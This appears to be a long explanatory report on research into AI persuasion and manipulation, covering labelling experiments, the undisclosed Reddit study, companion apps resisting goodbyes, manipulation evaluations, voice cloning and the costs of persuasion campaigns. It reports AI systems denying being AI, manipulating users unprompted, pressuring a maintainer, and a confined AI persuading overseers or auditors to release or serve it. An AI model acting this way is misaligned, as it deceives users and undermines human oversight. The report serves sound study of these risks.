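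### Labelling what AI writes

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, but a label may not make a message less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment conducted in July 2024 with 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four unfamiliar policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing.

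Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on average. The rise was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human one, and 0.1 points larger than with no label. Both differences could be due to chance. About 95 per cent of people who saw the AI label believed it, so they had not overlooked it.

The comparison with no label is more useful because a labelling law would normally leave human writing unmarked. In that comparison, the true effect of the label is probably between a loss of 1.7 points and a gain of 2.0. This range allows for a small protective effect, but not one large enough to make much difference to a campaign.

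Other studies have found that labels reduce persuasion. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which arguments were significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially if the supposed human was an expert. In another experiment, people thought less of the source but were just as willing to follow its advice. The label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues also called the AI an expert, which may have sounded like a recommendation. Older participants in that experiment did respond less to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points.

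Such a label identifies who wrote a message, but not why. In the experiment with sponsored books, concealing the chatbot's aim made its bias much harder to notice. Knowing the author also matters little when a message consists of evidence. The case for paying student athletes, for example, is equally strong whoever makes it. Authorship matters more when the writer offers personal experience as a reason to believe something.

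### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, without telling anyone there. Some comments were written as if by someone whose identity made the argument more credible, such as a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, the researchers used another model to estimate the poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier writing.

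Users of the forum award a "delta" to comments that change their view. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. They later decided not to publish, so the result has never been peer-reviewed.

The comparison also calls for caution because the human comments came from people who chose to reply, and the study did not randomly assign posters to receive a reply from a person or from AI. People who reply to strangers for fun may put less effort into persuading them, while the AI system was set up to persuade. The design also couldn't show whether the invented identities made the AI's comments more persuasive, which is the most important question for anyone interested in deception.

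The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. They objected that users had never agreed to take part and that the comments broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. They also said the researchers had switched from the kind of argument their ethics committee had approved to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful, and that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit said it would take legal action.

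The researchers' argument about realism was reasonable, since anyone running a covert campaign would use the same methods. But a made-up victim can hurt people who visit a forum to discuss sexual violence, even if no comment is harmful in itself. Some of the same questions can also be studied with consent. In the contest between AI and debaters, participants agreed to take part without knowing whether they would talk to a person or a program.

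### A week with a friend who was a program

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied the long courtship that comes before a request for money in romance and investment fraud. Participants consented to an experiment, but the researchers, with an ethics board's approval, deceived them about what it involved and explained everything afterwards.

Researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked inside fraud operations in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on finding victims and winning their trust, almost entirely in writing. All 34 insiders interviewed since late 2024 said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None of them described an operation that had handed the whole relationship over to AI. The insiders said forced labour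 was still cheaper than AI.

In the experiment, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, messaged two strangers on WhatsApp for a week. They had to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both were people, but one was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The conversations stayed friendly, not romantic, and both partners followed the same general plan for building trust. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

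| Outcome | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the app | 46% | 18% |
| Share of the volunteers' messages | 70 to 80% | 20 to 30% |

The volunteers also gave the AI partner significantly higher scores for trust. Several described it as a good listener, and one said its company was "almost addictive". A few wondered whether it was a program, but nearly all of them accepted its denials. It also recovered after forgetting someone's name.

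The study had only 22 participants, so the figures for the app amount to about ten people against four, and the two partners recommended different apps. The comparison also shows little about professional fraudsters. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who did the chatting as part of their normal jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced criminal might have done much better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over savings.

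The experiment shows fairly well that an AI can keep passing as human despite clues that it isn't. After the researchers revealed that one partner was AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which, so there had been clues. Nobody had given the volunteers a reason to look for a program, and they probably wouldn't have wanted to find one. Whitty's fraud victims also recognised warning signs afterwards that they had explained away at the time.

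Asking a chatbot directly whether it was an AI didn't help either. The researchers gave three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a human persona, then asked each model five versions of the question "are you an AI?", each version 20 times. The models kept to the human persona in all 300 answers. They dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

False identities don't always work. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in a test had used them to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

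### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps are openly AI. People use them for friendship, romance or support. The companies earn money from subscriptions, adverts and extras, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user tries to leave.

Researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six chatbot apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

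The definition was broad. The most common type of reply expressed surprise that the user was leaving so soon, as a friend might out of politeness. Replies that implied the user was abandoning the chatbot, or that described holding the user back by force, were harder to defend.

The audit can't show that the companies intended any of this. On several of the apps, users create the characters, and a model trained on fiction may produce a clingy partner without anyone asking for one. But the replies could be manipulative in Klenk's sense, which requires only carelessness.

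De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of these replies by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could then leave or keep chatting.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
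| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea that it existed only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

The researchers describe this as up to a 14-fold increase in engagement. In absolute terms, the most effective reply kept people for another 82 seconds.

This tactic worked by making people curious. Pleading with people or pretending to grab them made some angry, and they stayed to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra time. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back, and in about three-quarters of them the person had repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one person told the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

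An appeal to guilt therefore seems much less effective when it comes from a chatbot that someone has known for only 15 minutes. It may work better after months of daily conversation, but this experiment couldn't test that. The researchers compared chats of 5 and 15 minutes only for the reply that aroused curiosity, which doesn't depend on a relationship, and found no difference.

In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would respond to the app. The plea and the grab made them much more likely to say they would stop using it. The hint of one more thing to say did not, although people recognised it as somewhat manipulative. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid the plea and the grab, but little reason to give up the hint, which works best.

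### Guilt, fear and friendliness in arguments

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published the largest set of experiments on manipulation by a chatbot, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues). The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements.

About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them. For half of these participants, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and invented urgency. For the other half, its instructions were not to deceive.

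In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3 per cent of its messages when told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when not told to. The second figure suggests that a model with a goal will sometimes manipulate people without being asked.

But the extra manipulation achieved little. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot were equally effective, and both changed more opinions than the cards did. The manipulative version did better on a few other measures. For instance, it made more people firmer about an investment they already favoured and got more people to switch from one supplement to another.

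Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's opinions and behaviour, while disparaging other groups was associated with more change in opinions. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting. Another AI model identified the tactics. It agreed with experts on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but with human judges on only 57 per cent of a set chosen to be difficult.

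Akbulut and colleagues compared talking to a chatbot with reading cards, so part of the chatbot's advantage may come from conversation itself. Results varied a lot by topic and country. The chatbot did best on investments and worst on health, where the cards were unusually persuasive. In some experiments, participants in India were more willing than those in other countries to sign or pay for something, even where their opinions had strengthened less.

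Friendliness doesn't reliably make a chatbot more persuasive either. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people decide whether an invented city should approve a budget that experts recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same points each time. In some conversations it added praise and emojis, and in some it explained things in terms of the person's job or hobbies.

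The plain version of the assistant persuaded people most. Making it only friendly or only tailored made it less persuasive, but doing both worked about as well as doing neither. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to follow it, but its tone and tailoring did not work by raising trust. In every version, most people who had first approved the budget changed their decision after the chat.

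This seems to conflict with the week of WhatsApp messages, in which people trusted the partner they found warmer, but the friendliness in the two experiments had little in common. Yazan and colleagues tested only the effect of adding a compliment and an emoji to every answer, which can look like salesmanship, in a single session about a city nobody lived in. A partner who asks about someone's life each day, and seems to remember the answers, offers something many people want.

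### Lawsuits over self-harm

Researchers could not ethically test whether a chatbot can push a vulnerable person towards suicide, so the evidence comes mainly from lawsuits, which begin with the plaintiff's account.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on one of its characters, and that the company had designed the app to encourage such dependence without protecting children. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the ruling was not a finding about what the chatbot did. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided what caused his death.

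The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that over several months ChatGPT had drawn him away from his family and encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day the parents sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, but this general statement does not establish what happened in his case.

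The families are suing companies over how they designed and sold a product, so they don't have to prove a crime, as the prosecutors in Commonwealth v. Carter did. A court can also read what the chatbot wrote, but it would still have to decide how much those words contributed to the death of someone who may have been in distress before he started using the chatbot.

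## What changes when an AI speaks

The chatbots that beat debaters, raised money and passed as human for a week did all of it in writing. Similar systems can now talk by phone or through an animated face. Speaking might make them more persuasive, but they would also lose much of what seems to help them in text, the ability to write so much so quickly.

Voice may make a program more persuasive by making it seem more like a person. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that synthetic speech gives people a stronger sense than text does of dealing with somebody, even when they know the speaker is artificial. Listeners automatically treat intonation, accent and emotion as signs of who is talking and what they want. The paper cites an experiment by Voorveld and colleagues (2025) in which synthetic speech that adapted to what the user had said was more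 persuasive than equivalent text.

A voice might help an AI more with requests than with arguments, because refusing a favour is probably more awkward on a live call than in writing. But that awkwardness may depend on believing there is a person to disappoint. Someone who knows the caller is a program can hang up without feeling rude, so a voice would probably help an AI most with people who think it is human.

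### How much an AI can say aloud

In the contest with debaters, AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second. If we assume that people speak at about 150 words a minute, and that an AI voice has to speak at about the same pace to be understood, one of those replies would take about two minutes to say:

294 ÷ 150 = 1.96 minutes

Someone who reads 240 words a minute would finish the same reply in about 74 seconds.

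People gain from speaking as much as AI loses. The debaters took about 95 seconds to produce a reply of 54 words. If they had talked for 95 seconds, they could have said more than four times as much:

150 × (95 ÷ 60) = 237.5 words

The difference is larger over a whole conversation. The typed figures below are the average length of a reply multiplied by the average number of exchanges in the second experiment. The spoken figures assume a 14-minute conversation in which the persuader talks for half the time.

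| Conversation | AI | Coached debater | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | About 1,900 words | About 280 words | 6.9 to 1 |
| Spoken | About 1,050 words | About 1,050 words | 1 to 1 |

AI's lead over people may therefore be largest in text. This is an inference from how fast people type and talk. Hackenburg and colleagues leave audio and video to future research, but the inference fits their finding that AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write at the debaters' length and speed.

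With equal speaking time, an AI on the phone might still present more facts in seven minutes than a debater could. Even the slowed-down AI made more than twice as many fact-checkable claims as the coached debaters. But a listener can't go back over a dense passage as a reader can, and the debaters would be using a skill they had practised for years. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more in settings such as courtrooms.

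A good test would randomly assign people to an AI or a human debater, and to typing or a phone call, with the same issues, the same amount of time and a control conversation in each channel. If the inference is right, the AI's lead over the debater will be smaller by phone. Another group could read the AI's replies as they appeared on screen at 150 words a minute, which would help separate the effect of the slower pace from that of the voice.

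The experiment would have to be large because it compares one difference with another. In the typed contest, about 1,000 conversations with coached debaters gave an estimate of AI's lead with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. If the estimate for each channel had that margin, the margin on the change between them would be about 2.3 points. Researchers could tell if a 4-point lead had vanished, but they would probably miss a fall to 3 points.

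### Talking avatars and a text chatbot

In 2024, outside testers looked for faults in early versions of GPT-4o that could take in and produce both speech and text, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. GPT-4o is now an old model, and looking for faults differs from randomly assigning people to speech or text and measuring how much each persuades them.

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, randomly assigned 576 Americans to one of four talking avatars, a text chatbot or no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. Those who had a conversation spoke to the avatar or typed to the chatbot for at least five minutes. Before and after, everyone did a simulated shopping task, picking one product from each pair on a screen.

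All four avatars led people to choose more sustainable products than the text chatbot did. The fairest comparison is between the chatbot and the avatar of an unnamed woman, because both had an ordinary persona and similar instructions. But the avatar had a face as well as a voice, and people spoke to it instead of typing, so the result can't show which of these caused the effect.

The text chatbot also seems to have been unusually weak. The avatars' advantage over it ranged from 0.398 to 0.604 on the researchers' measure, and their advantage over no conversation ranged from 0.401 to 0.609. These ranges are almost identical, so talking to the chatbot had practically no effect on what people chose.

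The instructions may explain this result. The chatbot and the avatars all kept their turns short, could bring up a comparison with refill packs once, and otherwise gave figures only when someone asked. Chatbots that changed political opinions did nearly the opposite. The experiment is good evidence that a talking avatar can beat a chatbot that writes little and volunteers few facts, but weak evidence about one that answers with 294 words of facts. People who spoke may also have got through more conversation in five minutes than people who typed.

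The avatars had less effect on attitudes than on product choices. Only the whale significantly improved people's environmental attitudes compared with no conversation. About two months later, 287 people returned. Some had talked to their assigned partner again in the meantime. Those assigned to the whale still chose more sustainable products than the group with no conversation, but the whale was not clearly better than the other avatars. Nobody bought anything at any stage, so we don't know whether people would have paid more for the greener shampoo.

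Voices and faces had less of an advantage in other comparisons. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a study of Future You, a chatbot that plays the user's older self, in which text, voice and avatar versions had similar effects. They also cite an experiment in a virtual environment where giving the agent a body made it feel more present but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks.

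GPT-5 has persuaded people both in text and aloud. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), it argued against people's opinions on general questions, such as whether social media make people stupid. It changed more opinions than control conversations did, both among the 32 people who typed and among the 24 who used audio. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect a difference between text and audio only if it were at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which would be very large for this kind of research. The people using audio could also read a transcript during the conversation, and each clip was limited to 30 seconds, or about 75 words, so the format was closer to exchanging voice messages with subtitles than to a phone call.

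### Which voice the AI uses

Larger experiments have compared one AI voice with another. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers at Brigham Young University had AI agents phone 4,300 people and try to change their views on a political topic. They gave every agent the same instructions but randomly assigned it a male or female voice. Isolating the effect of the voice is hard with human callers, because men and women may also argue differently.

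Overall, the male and female voices were equally persuasive. But the female voices did worse when they took positions that conflict with stereotypes about women, while the male voices did no worse when they went against stereotypes about men. A speaker's voice can therefore make the same arguments less convincing. Because everyone talked by phone, the experiment can't show whether the agents would have been more or less persuasive in writing.

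In five field experiments with 123,946 automated sales calls, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, found no voice that worked best everywhere. Gentle and stern tones did better than a flirtatious one, and statements did better than questions. The apparent age of the voice made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. The results also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product and whether it was a weekend.

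In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether sounding human makes a voice more persuasive. They used a symptom checker, a program that suggests what might be wrong with someone. For each of eight invented patients, 81 people read a description of the symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard a recommendation of two or three sentences and chose again. The lifelike voice breathed audibly and said "ähm" (the experiment was in German), while the robotic voice was flat and mechanical.

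| Recommendation | Changed their diagnosis | Average change in confidence (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first choice | 1.2% of cases | +0.96 |
| Contradicted the first choice | 45.7% of cases | −0.09 |

Participants thought the lifelike voice was warmer and more trustworthy, but it had no detectable advantage. The researchers could rule out all but a small difference in confidence, but their estimate for changes of diagnosis was very imprecise. Participants rated both voices as fairly artificial, so a more realistic voice might have had a larger effect. They were mostly young people from the researchers' own networks, judging illnesses that weren't theirs.

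The study had no text version, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their diagnosis after reading the same sentences. The voices may have mattered little because people were responding to the content or because they assumed the program knew more than they did.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an experiment by Dubiel and co-authors in which the quality of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices, even though the options were the same. They also cite a survey reporting that people generally like human-like voices more and often trust them more, but that the evidence on whether these voices are more persuasive is inconsistent.

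A friendly manner doesn't clearly make a speaking AI more persuasive either. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. One version of the model took the side of feminism, another took the opposing side, and a third had no side to promote, but even the third moved opinions in favour of feminism. In nearly every conversation, the model was socially sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or accommodated people. This affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because there were few conversations without sycophancy for comparison.

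### Daily conversations and podcasts

A voice could also influence people slowly, by making them attached to a chatbot they talk to every day. Romance fraudsters build closeness in writing, and that closeness might be easier to build with a voice. Phang and colleagues (2025), cited by Gausen and colleagues, found more signs of emotion and social connection in people's voice conversations with a chatbot than in their typed ones. But people who want company may be more likely to choose voice in the first place.

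Fang and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by randomly assigning people to a text chatbot or one of two voice versions for four weeks. According to *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026), the choice between text and voice had no significant effect on how lonely people were or how much they socialised with other people. This is some evidence against the fear that a voice by itself draws people away from their friends. It doesn't show whether, after a month of use, people would be quicker to follow advice or hand over money if the chatbot asked aloud rather than in text.

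People also listen to AI without talking to it. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 483 people both an AI-generated podcast and a page of search results on a disputed question, such as whether obesity is a disease. Those who heard the podcast first changed their opinions more than those who saw the search results first.

This result can't be attributed to sound alone, because a podcast tells one continuous story, while a page of search results offers ten links and a short summary, and readers decide what to open. Comparing the podcast with its transcript would better test what the voices added. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found no significant difference in attitude change between podcasts and search results.

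### Cloned voices and unidentified callers

A program on the phone can be harder to recognise than one on a screen, where a company can put a label beside the chat. Someone who suspects that a caller is a program may have little choice but to ask it. Gausen and colleagues tested how AI systems respond to that question in 7,000 typed cases and 42,000 spoken ones. The systems often disclosed that they were AI under ordinary instructions, much less often when given a human character to play, and hardly ever when instructed to deny it. The rates also differed between text and voice and between developers, so an honest answer in a chat doesn't guarantee one on the phone.

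A synthetic voice could also reassure a fraud victim who wants proof that somebody real is writing, with nobody there at all.

A cloned voice also lets a caller exploit the listener's trust in the person it imitates. Gausen and colleagues list voice cloning for financial fraud among recent incidents. Suppose Ruth gets a call from someone who sounds exactly like her brother and says he needs £2,000 by this evening. She may believe the caller because she trusts her brother, even if she finds the caller charmless and the story poorly told.

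The advantage comes from the borrowed identity, so it doesn't show whether AI speech is generally more persuasive than AI text. Fraudsters also impersonate people in writing, as in business email compromise. To measure what the voice itself adds, an experiment would have to compare a stranger's voice with a stranger's text, or a brother's voice with a message from the brother's own account. Ruth can protect herself much as the accounts clerk can, by hanging up and ringing her brother on the number she already has.

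## What limiting an AI to text prevents

An AI limited to text can't, for example, clone a relative's voice or keep someone on the phone until refusing becomes awkward. This mainly weakens requests, since strangers agree to far fewer favours by email than in person. It weakens arguments much less, because chatbots already argue very well in text.

Limiting an AI to text also makes it easier to supervise. A person or a program can read every message before it goes out, compare it with what the AI wrote last week, or hold it back for an hour, which isn't possible with speech in a live phone call.

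These benefits depend on people being the only readers of the AI's text. Many AI agents work by writing text commands that a computer runs. Such an agent can move money or copy files without persuading anyone, so limiting it to text hardly restricts it. The harder case is an AI whose text has no effect until a person acts on it.

### The case that text is enough

People who think that such an AI could still be dangerous rely on four claims:

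1. Written words can change what some people believe and do.
2. AI is at least as good at this as skilled people.
3. AI can reach many people, or the few whose decisions matter.
4. Those people can do things for the AI that it can't do itself.

If all four claims are true, an AI confined to text can still have effects well beyond text, but the claims don't show that an AI would ever try to have them. A fraudster or a political campaign could supply the motive. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that AI systems with aims of their own might try to sway the people who audit them.

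The claim about written words is only that they move some people, and the emails and forged invoices that cost Google and Facebook more than $120 million are enough to establish it. Text still usually fails. Almost nobody answers a cold email, and most of the change in opinion after a chat fades within months. How often text works matters more for the claim about reach.

One objection to the claim about skill is that debaters and canvassers don't normally type, and Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better. But for the argument to hold, AI only has to match skilled people, and it tied with coached debaters even when it wrote at human length and speed.

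There is much less evidence about serious requests. Researchers have measured small donations and signatures, but they can't ethically test whether an AI is better than an experienced criminal at talking people out of their savings. In some old wagers, players acting as a confined AI reportedly persuaded others through a text terminal to release it, but this is weak evidence because the transcripts are unpublished and the players selected themselves.

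Developers could train their models to refuse, but in the experiment that Chen and colleagues ran in August 2025, chatbots from four companies never refused to argue the side they were assigned. That is reasonable, since arguing about tuition fees is a normal part of politics, but it shows how hard it is to write a rule for refusals. An honest campaigner and a manipulator may ask for the same message, just as Owen's true and false emails about his boiler were identical.

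A person whom an AI persuades to act on its behalf may still change her mind, do the job badly or lack the authority to do it. These limits matter when a plan needs many people to cooperate for months. They offer little protection when a single person can finish the job in a few minutes, as when an accounts clerk sends a payment or a system administrator gives a program access to more computers. The danger therefore depends on what the reader can do alone as well as on how persuasive the AI is.

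### Reaching a whole population

Most experiments on persuasion begin once someone has agreed to take part, but a campaign first has to get people to reply. A simple model includes this step:

average effect among those contacted = share who take part × effect per conversation × share that lasts

Suppose that an AI writes to a million people and 2 per cent of them have a proper conversation with it. That 2 per cent is an assumption. If each conversation moves opinion by 12.9 points, as in the contest with debaters and canvassers, the average across everyone contacted is:

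0.02 × 12.9 = 0.26 points

Only 1.9 of the 12.9 points remained five to ten months later, which leaves 0.02 × 1.9 = 0.04 points. The table repeats this calculation for other participation rates. Its middle column assumes that a third of the effect remains after a month, roughly the share that *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports for experiments on election candidates.

| Share who take part | Effect at once (points) | After a month | After five to ten months |
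|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2% | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 12.9 | 4.3 | 1.9 |

The model leaves out people who pass an argument on to their friends, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate. It also assumes that people who answer an unexpected message respond as strongly as paid volunteers, which probably makes the estimate too high.

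A campaign can improve its results by making its messages more persuasive or by getting them to more people. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that exposure usually matters more because it varies much more than persuasiveness does. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. For instance, a message that moves 10,000 readers by 3 points each has less total effect than one that moves a million readers by a tenth of a point each.

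This may partly explain why AI has not transformed elections. Researchers writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute argue that the worst predictions about generative AI in recent national elections did not come true, partly because of how people choose what to read and whom to trust. Simon thinks that elected leaders who ignore the law are a much greater threat than persuasive chatbots (*AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*).

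The 20 per cent row may better fit a company whose chatbot people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. These people start the conversations themselves, so the company doesn't have to pay for their attention. It would influence them by deciding which positions its models argue for. If one popular chatbot leaned slightly towards one side for years, it could well affect more people than any campaign that sends messages to strangers.

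### The price of a persuaded voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of persuading voters, including the cost of getting their attention. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, which persuaded people about as well as campaign adverts did.

The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people wrote at least one message to it. Including about 5 cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. In their first experiment, a month after the conversation, support for the policy was still about 5 percentage points higher than in the control group. A campaign would therefore need about 20 conversations to gain one lasting supporter, at a cost of $74. Paying people a dollar to chat reduced this to $53, and recruiting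 them through Prolific reduced it to $48. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* that the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives a range of $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

The $100 figure is for YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip. At the prices campaigns paid in 2024, one view cost about 5 cents. Viewers waiting for another video pay less attention than participants in an experiment, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the experimental effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. The researchers used the lowest, reasoning that real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident.

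| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert, lowest expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| YouTube advert, median expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts and a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

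Applying the median answer to the researchers' own calculation gives the $7 row, in which adverts are far cheaper than chatbots. The researchers applied no such discount to chatbots, even though the transcripts suggested that people who came through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than the paid participants. The study therefore doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper.

The newer chatbots in the later comparison by Chen, Kalla and Le had about one and a half times the effect of an advert on the question of tuition fees. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, the cost per voter would fall to between $32 and $50, still several times the $7 estimate for adverts.

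Adverts are also much easier to scale up. The advert offering a dollar reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least twice, a rate of 0.9 per cent. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing it to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would win 57,000 votes. Talking to all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active users in the United States would win about 5,500. YouTube estimated that a month of adverts would reach 42 million people, which would win 21,000 votes using the lowest expert estimate and 294,000 using the median.

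Fifty-seven thousand votes could decide a close election if they were all in the right state. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 11,800 votes. At the rates above, the advert would gain an average of 0.00044 votes per person who saw it, so a campaign would have to show it to nearly 27 million people, about two and a half times Georgia's population, to gain 11,800 votes.

### One official or one lonely user

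An average over a million people is a poor guide to an attempt to influence one of them. Suppose an AI is trying to get a particular official to approve a contract. She reads messages about contracts as part of her job, so the share who take part is close to 100 per cent. It doesn't matter if her opinion drifts back within a month, because by then she will have signed. Two of the three numbers in the model therefore offer no protection, and the outcome depends on whether the conversation persuades her.

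The AI may not need that official in particular. If 50 people could each do what it wants, and each has a 2 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64 per cent

This assumes that nobody warns anyone else. Suppose instead that the AI approaches people one at a time, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of agreeing and a 10 per cent chance of reporting the message, which ends the attempt. The chance that the AI succeeds before someone reports it then falls to about one in six. Both percentages are invented, but the comparison suggests that an organisation can gain a lot by making suspicious messages easy to report, even if its staff become no better at resisting them.

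A population average also poorly describes a lonely user of a companion chatbot. He opens the app himself, so nobody has to win his attention, and he comes back the next day, so the effect of one conversation may not have time to fade. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them and grow attached to them. Their experiments didn't test this, since each person had only one conversation.

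Harm of this kind can also be too rare to show up in surveys. If a chatbot with 100 million users talked one in 100,000 of them into giving away their savings, that would be 1,000 people, too few for an opinion poll to detect.

### Safeguards

Since people rarely notice false claims in a chat, the most useful safeguards are those that work without anyone spotting a lie.

Checking a message through a second channel, as an accounts clerk does when she rings a supplier, protects people against a false identity or a false fact. It protects them much less against a message that is accurate but one-sided, and someone in love with an invented person may refuse to check at all.

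A delay removes the false urgency that fraudsters rely on and gives people time to ask someone else. It may also let the persuasion wear off, but few decisions can wait a month, and researchers have not shown how much a single night would help. A delay helps little if the AI can keep writing during it, as romance fraudsters do.

Requiring two people to approve a decision helps because the AI has to persuade both. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being deceived, and they decide independently, the chance that both are deceived is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. In practice the second person may simply trust the first. If she agrees half the time when he has been deceived, the chance rises to 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent, ten times as high. An organisation can keep the two decisions more independent by giving the second person the underlying documents instead of the AI's summary or her colleague's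 recommendation. This works for payments and computer access within an organisation, but it doesn't protect people's personal bank accounts, which they can empty without a colleague's approval.

Limits on length and speed eliminated AI's lead over coached debaters, and they would cut the number of claims a careful reader has to check to about a third. But AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and a program that waits 90 seconds before each reply can still talk to thousands of people at once. To reduce that reach, a company would have to limit how many people the program can contact. Slow, short replies would also make a chatbot worse at most of the things people use it for, and a criminal running his own model would ignore the limits.

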